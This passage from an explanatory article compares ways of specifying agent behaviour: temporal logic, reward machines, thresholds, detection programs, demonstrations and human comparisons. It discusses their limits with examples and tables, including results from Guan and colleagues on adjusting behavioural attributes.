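The policy needs this memory as well. If the character starts between the guard and the castle, it passes its starting point twice and has to go a different way each time. A policy that receives only the position would have to choose at random to do that. Each yes-or-no fact in memory can also double the number of states. If the character had ten errands to run in any order, remembering which ones it had done would multiply the states by up to 1,024.

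Temporal logic expresses the same requirement in a formula:

(¬castle U guard) ∧ ◇castle

The symbol ¬ means "not", U means "until", ∧ means "and", and ◇ means "eventually". The formula is true if the character stays out of the castle until it has visited the guard, and enters the castle at some point. Software can translate a formula like this into an automaton much like the one in the table, so the designer doesn't have to work out the memory by hand.

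A formula is either true or false for a run, which makes it good for absolute requirements and poor for matters of degree. For example, in a game that never ends, a policy with a 0.01% chance of touching lava at each step has a 37% chance of avoiding it for 10,000 steps, but will almost certainly touch it eventually. The formula "never touch lava" therefore gives this policy a score of 0 and one that never touches lava a score of 1. Discounted rewards, even with a reward machine, can't make such a sharp distinction, because a tiny change in a policy changes its expected reward only slightly. But the castle formula doesn't give a higher score for arriving sooner. Subramani and colleagues show that temporal logic can't even put three deterministic policies in strict order when the outcome of every action is certain.

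A designer can combine a formula with a threshold, for example by requiring the castle formula to hold in 99% of runs. The formula determines whether a whole run passes, and the threshold sets the fraction of runs that must pass.

In principle, the multi-objective family that includes constraints can express every ranking of policies that temporal logic and reward machines can, provided the policies have no memory. But it may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. On a ten-by-ten grid with five actions, that would be 50,000 rewards (100 × 5 × 100). Subramani and colleagues doubt that the most expressive methods are practical to optimise.

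The result also fails once policies have memory. Suppose the character that tosses a coin in each room is joined by a second, which tosses a coin in the first room and then takes the door of the other colour in the next. Both use each colour of door half the time, so no combination of average rates can distinguish them, but only the second always completes the task. A reward machine that records the first colour can distinguish them.

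Methods that learn from people can have these limits too. Subramani and colleagues point out that many reward models, including the one behind the simulated backflips, assign a number to each step and so assume a Markov reward. If a tester always prefers clips in which the character visits the guard first, a reward model whose only input is the character's current position can't learn that preference.

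Behavioural cloning uses no reward but can fail for a related reason. If half the recordings show "red, then blue" and half show "blue, then red", a cloned network without memory learns to choose each colour half the time in both rooms. Like the character that tosses a coin twice, it fails in half of its runs, even though every recording was correct.

### Whether a program can detect the behaviour

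Being able to represent a behaviour is useful only if someone can write the specification. For thresholds and formulas, that requires a program that detects the behaviour. Such a program is easy to write for lava, because it can read the type of tile under the character. It is also easy to write for the marker, because it can compare the direction of the character's gaze with the direction of the marker and check for walls in between.

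Detecting an event is a separate problem from deciding how bad it is. Abel and colleagues quote Littman and colleagues on the difficulty of putting a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. A designer might be able to detect both events without knowing what penalties to give them. Thresholds help because the designer can choose an acceptable rate for each event instead of a penalty.

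A designer can write tests for jerky movements, uneven steps or a tilted body, but a character could pass all of them and still look unnatural. Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, call the missing information tacit knowledge, which people can use to recognise good movement but can't easily put into a formula.

As Roy concedes, some behaviours may not fit an indicator function, and the detection test gives a rough idea of where the boundary lies.

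Which behaviours each approach can express also depends on what the system can detect. In a game, a wet floor is as easy to detect as lava, but a real robot needs a suitable sensor or a trained classifier. An AI model can act as the detector for a quality that nobody can define, but the designer then has to check its judgements.

### Letting people adjust a quality

Guan and colleagues developed a method for cases in which people can't define the behaviour they want but can say how it should change. For example, the owner of a household robot may want it to walk more softly and take smaller steps at night. Their main version works as follows:

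1. Developers rank a set of clips by each attribute, for instance by how softly the robot walks.
2. A neural network learns from the rankings to score any clip for each attribute, using the same statistical model as ordinary comparisons.
3. A reward function learns to favour clips whose scores are close to a chosen target. This step needs no further human labels.
4. The user watches the robot and asks for more or less of an attribute. The program adjusts the target and shows the new behaviour, until the user is satisfied.

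A second version has no target scores. It learns to make the smallest noticeable change to the clip the user has just seen, which makes new attributes easier to add but distant goals slower to reach.

Guan and colleagues tested four variants of the method on nine attributes in four simulated tasks, with 20 target behaviours per task. An attempt failed if it wasn't close enough to the target after 500 pieces of feedback. The table compares the variants with learning from ordinary comparisons. Its feedback figures are averages over successful attempts.

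| Task | Success with attributes | Pieces of feedback | Success with comparisons | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 70–100% | 3–7 | 100% | 162 |
| Lifting with a robot arm | 70–100% | 3–12 | 60% | 160 |
| Moving like a snake | 55–85% | 4–6 | 5% | None reported |
| Walking | 90–100% | 4–5 | 100% | 85 |

The feedback figures don't include the developers' work. The method needed about 200 labelled clips to learn two attributes. In the walking task, each user gives roughly 80 fewer answers, so the total saving would exceed the labelling work by the third user if labelling a clip takes about as long as answering a comparison. For a single user with an unusual wish, ordinary comparisons could take less work overall.

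The method had more trouble near the extremes, such as very soft or very reckless movement. In one failure, the program raised the target for step size, but the robot's steps didn't get longer and the search got stuck. It also succeeded less often when the match to the target had to be closer.

The experiments provide less evidence about tacit qualities than the method's purpose suggests. The researchers chose attributes that a program could measure, at least approximately, because they needed numbers to judge success. Step size and the distance to the following car would pass the detection test, and a designer could limit them directly. The results show that adjusting known attributes takes much less feedback than making comparisons, but not how well the method would work for a quality like "natural", on which developers' own rankings might differ.

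### What recordings and clips leave out

Demonstrations can convey natural movement without anyone defining it, but they contain only what the expert encountered and could do. Suppose a bridge in the game collapses in one run out of 200. There is a 78% chance that fifty recorded runs include no collapse, in which case the agent would have no example of how to respond. As the kart driver showed, recording more ordinary runs may not help with unusual situations.

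An expert also can't record a behaviour they can't perform, such as the one-legged robot's backflip. Guan and colleagues note that ordinary users usually can't record a robot's movements, and that searching a large collection of existing recordings for the right behaviour can be frustrating.

Comparisons have a similar gap, because a tester can judge only what the clips show. In 700 comparisons between clips of 25 steps, a tester sees 35,000 steps. If an accident happens once every 100,000 steps, there is about a 70% chance that no clip shows it. The same applies to good behaviour, so a tester who wants the character to vault over the lava can't express this by choosing between two clips in which it walks.

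A designer who thinks of a missing situation can stage it, for example by animating a vault for the tester to judge. A written rule may be quicker if the right response is simple, such as "leave the bridge when it shakes", but a staged demonstration is probably easier if the response is a complicated series of jumps.

The table below compares what each method can convey, assuming that training works. "Rules with memory" covers temporal logic and reward machines.

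| Behaviour | Event tests with thresholds | Rules with memory | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying off lava | Yes: a program can read the tile type | Yes: "never in lava" is a short formula | Partly: recordings show avoidance but not how bad lava is | Yes, if some clips contain lava |
| Facing the marker 90% of the time | Yes: the threshold states the rate | Partly: the rule also needs a counter or a threshold | Partly: the agent copies whatever rate the player kept | Poorly: a reward added up step by step can't reliably hold a rate |
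| Visiting A before B | Only if the test covers the whole run or the state includes memory | Yes: the rule records whether A has happened | Yes, if the network receives enough of the history | Only if clips show both visits and the reward model has memory |
| Moving naturally | No: nobody can write a complete test | No: the formula needs the same test | Yes, if the expert's body is similar enough to the agent's | Yes: people can recognise it, though they often disagree |
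| Responding to a rare emergency | Yes, if the designer foresees it and can detect the right response | Yes, on the same condition | Rarely: most sets of recordings won't include it | Rarely: the emergency has to appear in a clip |
| A feat no person can perform | Yes, if a program can detect success | Yes: a backflip could be "upside down, then upright" | No: nobody can record it | Yes: people can judge the agent's attempts |
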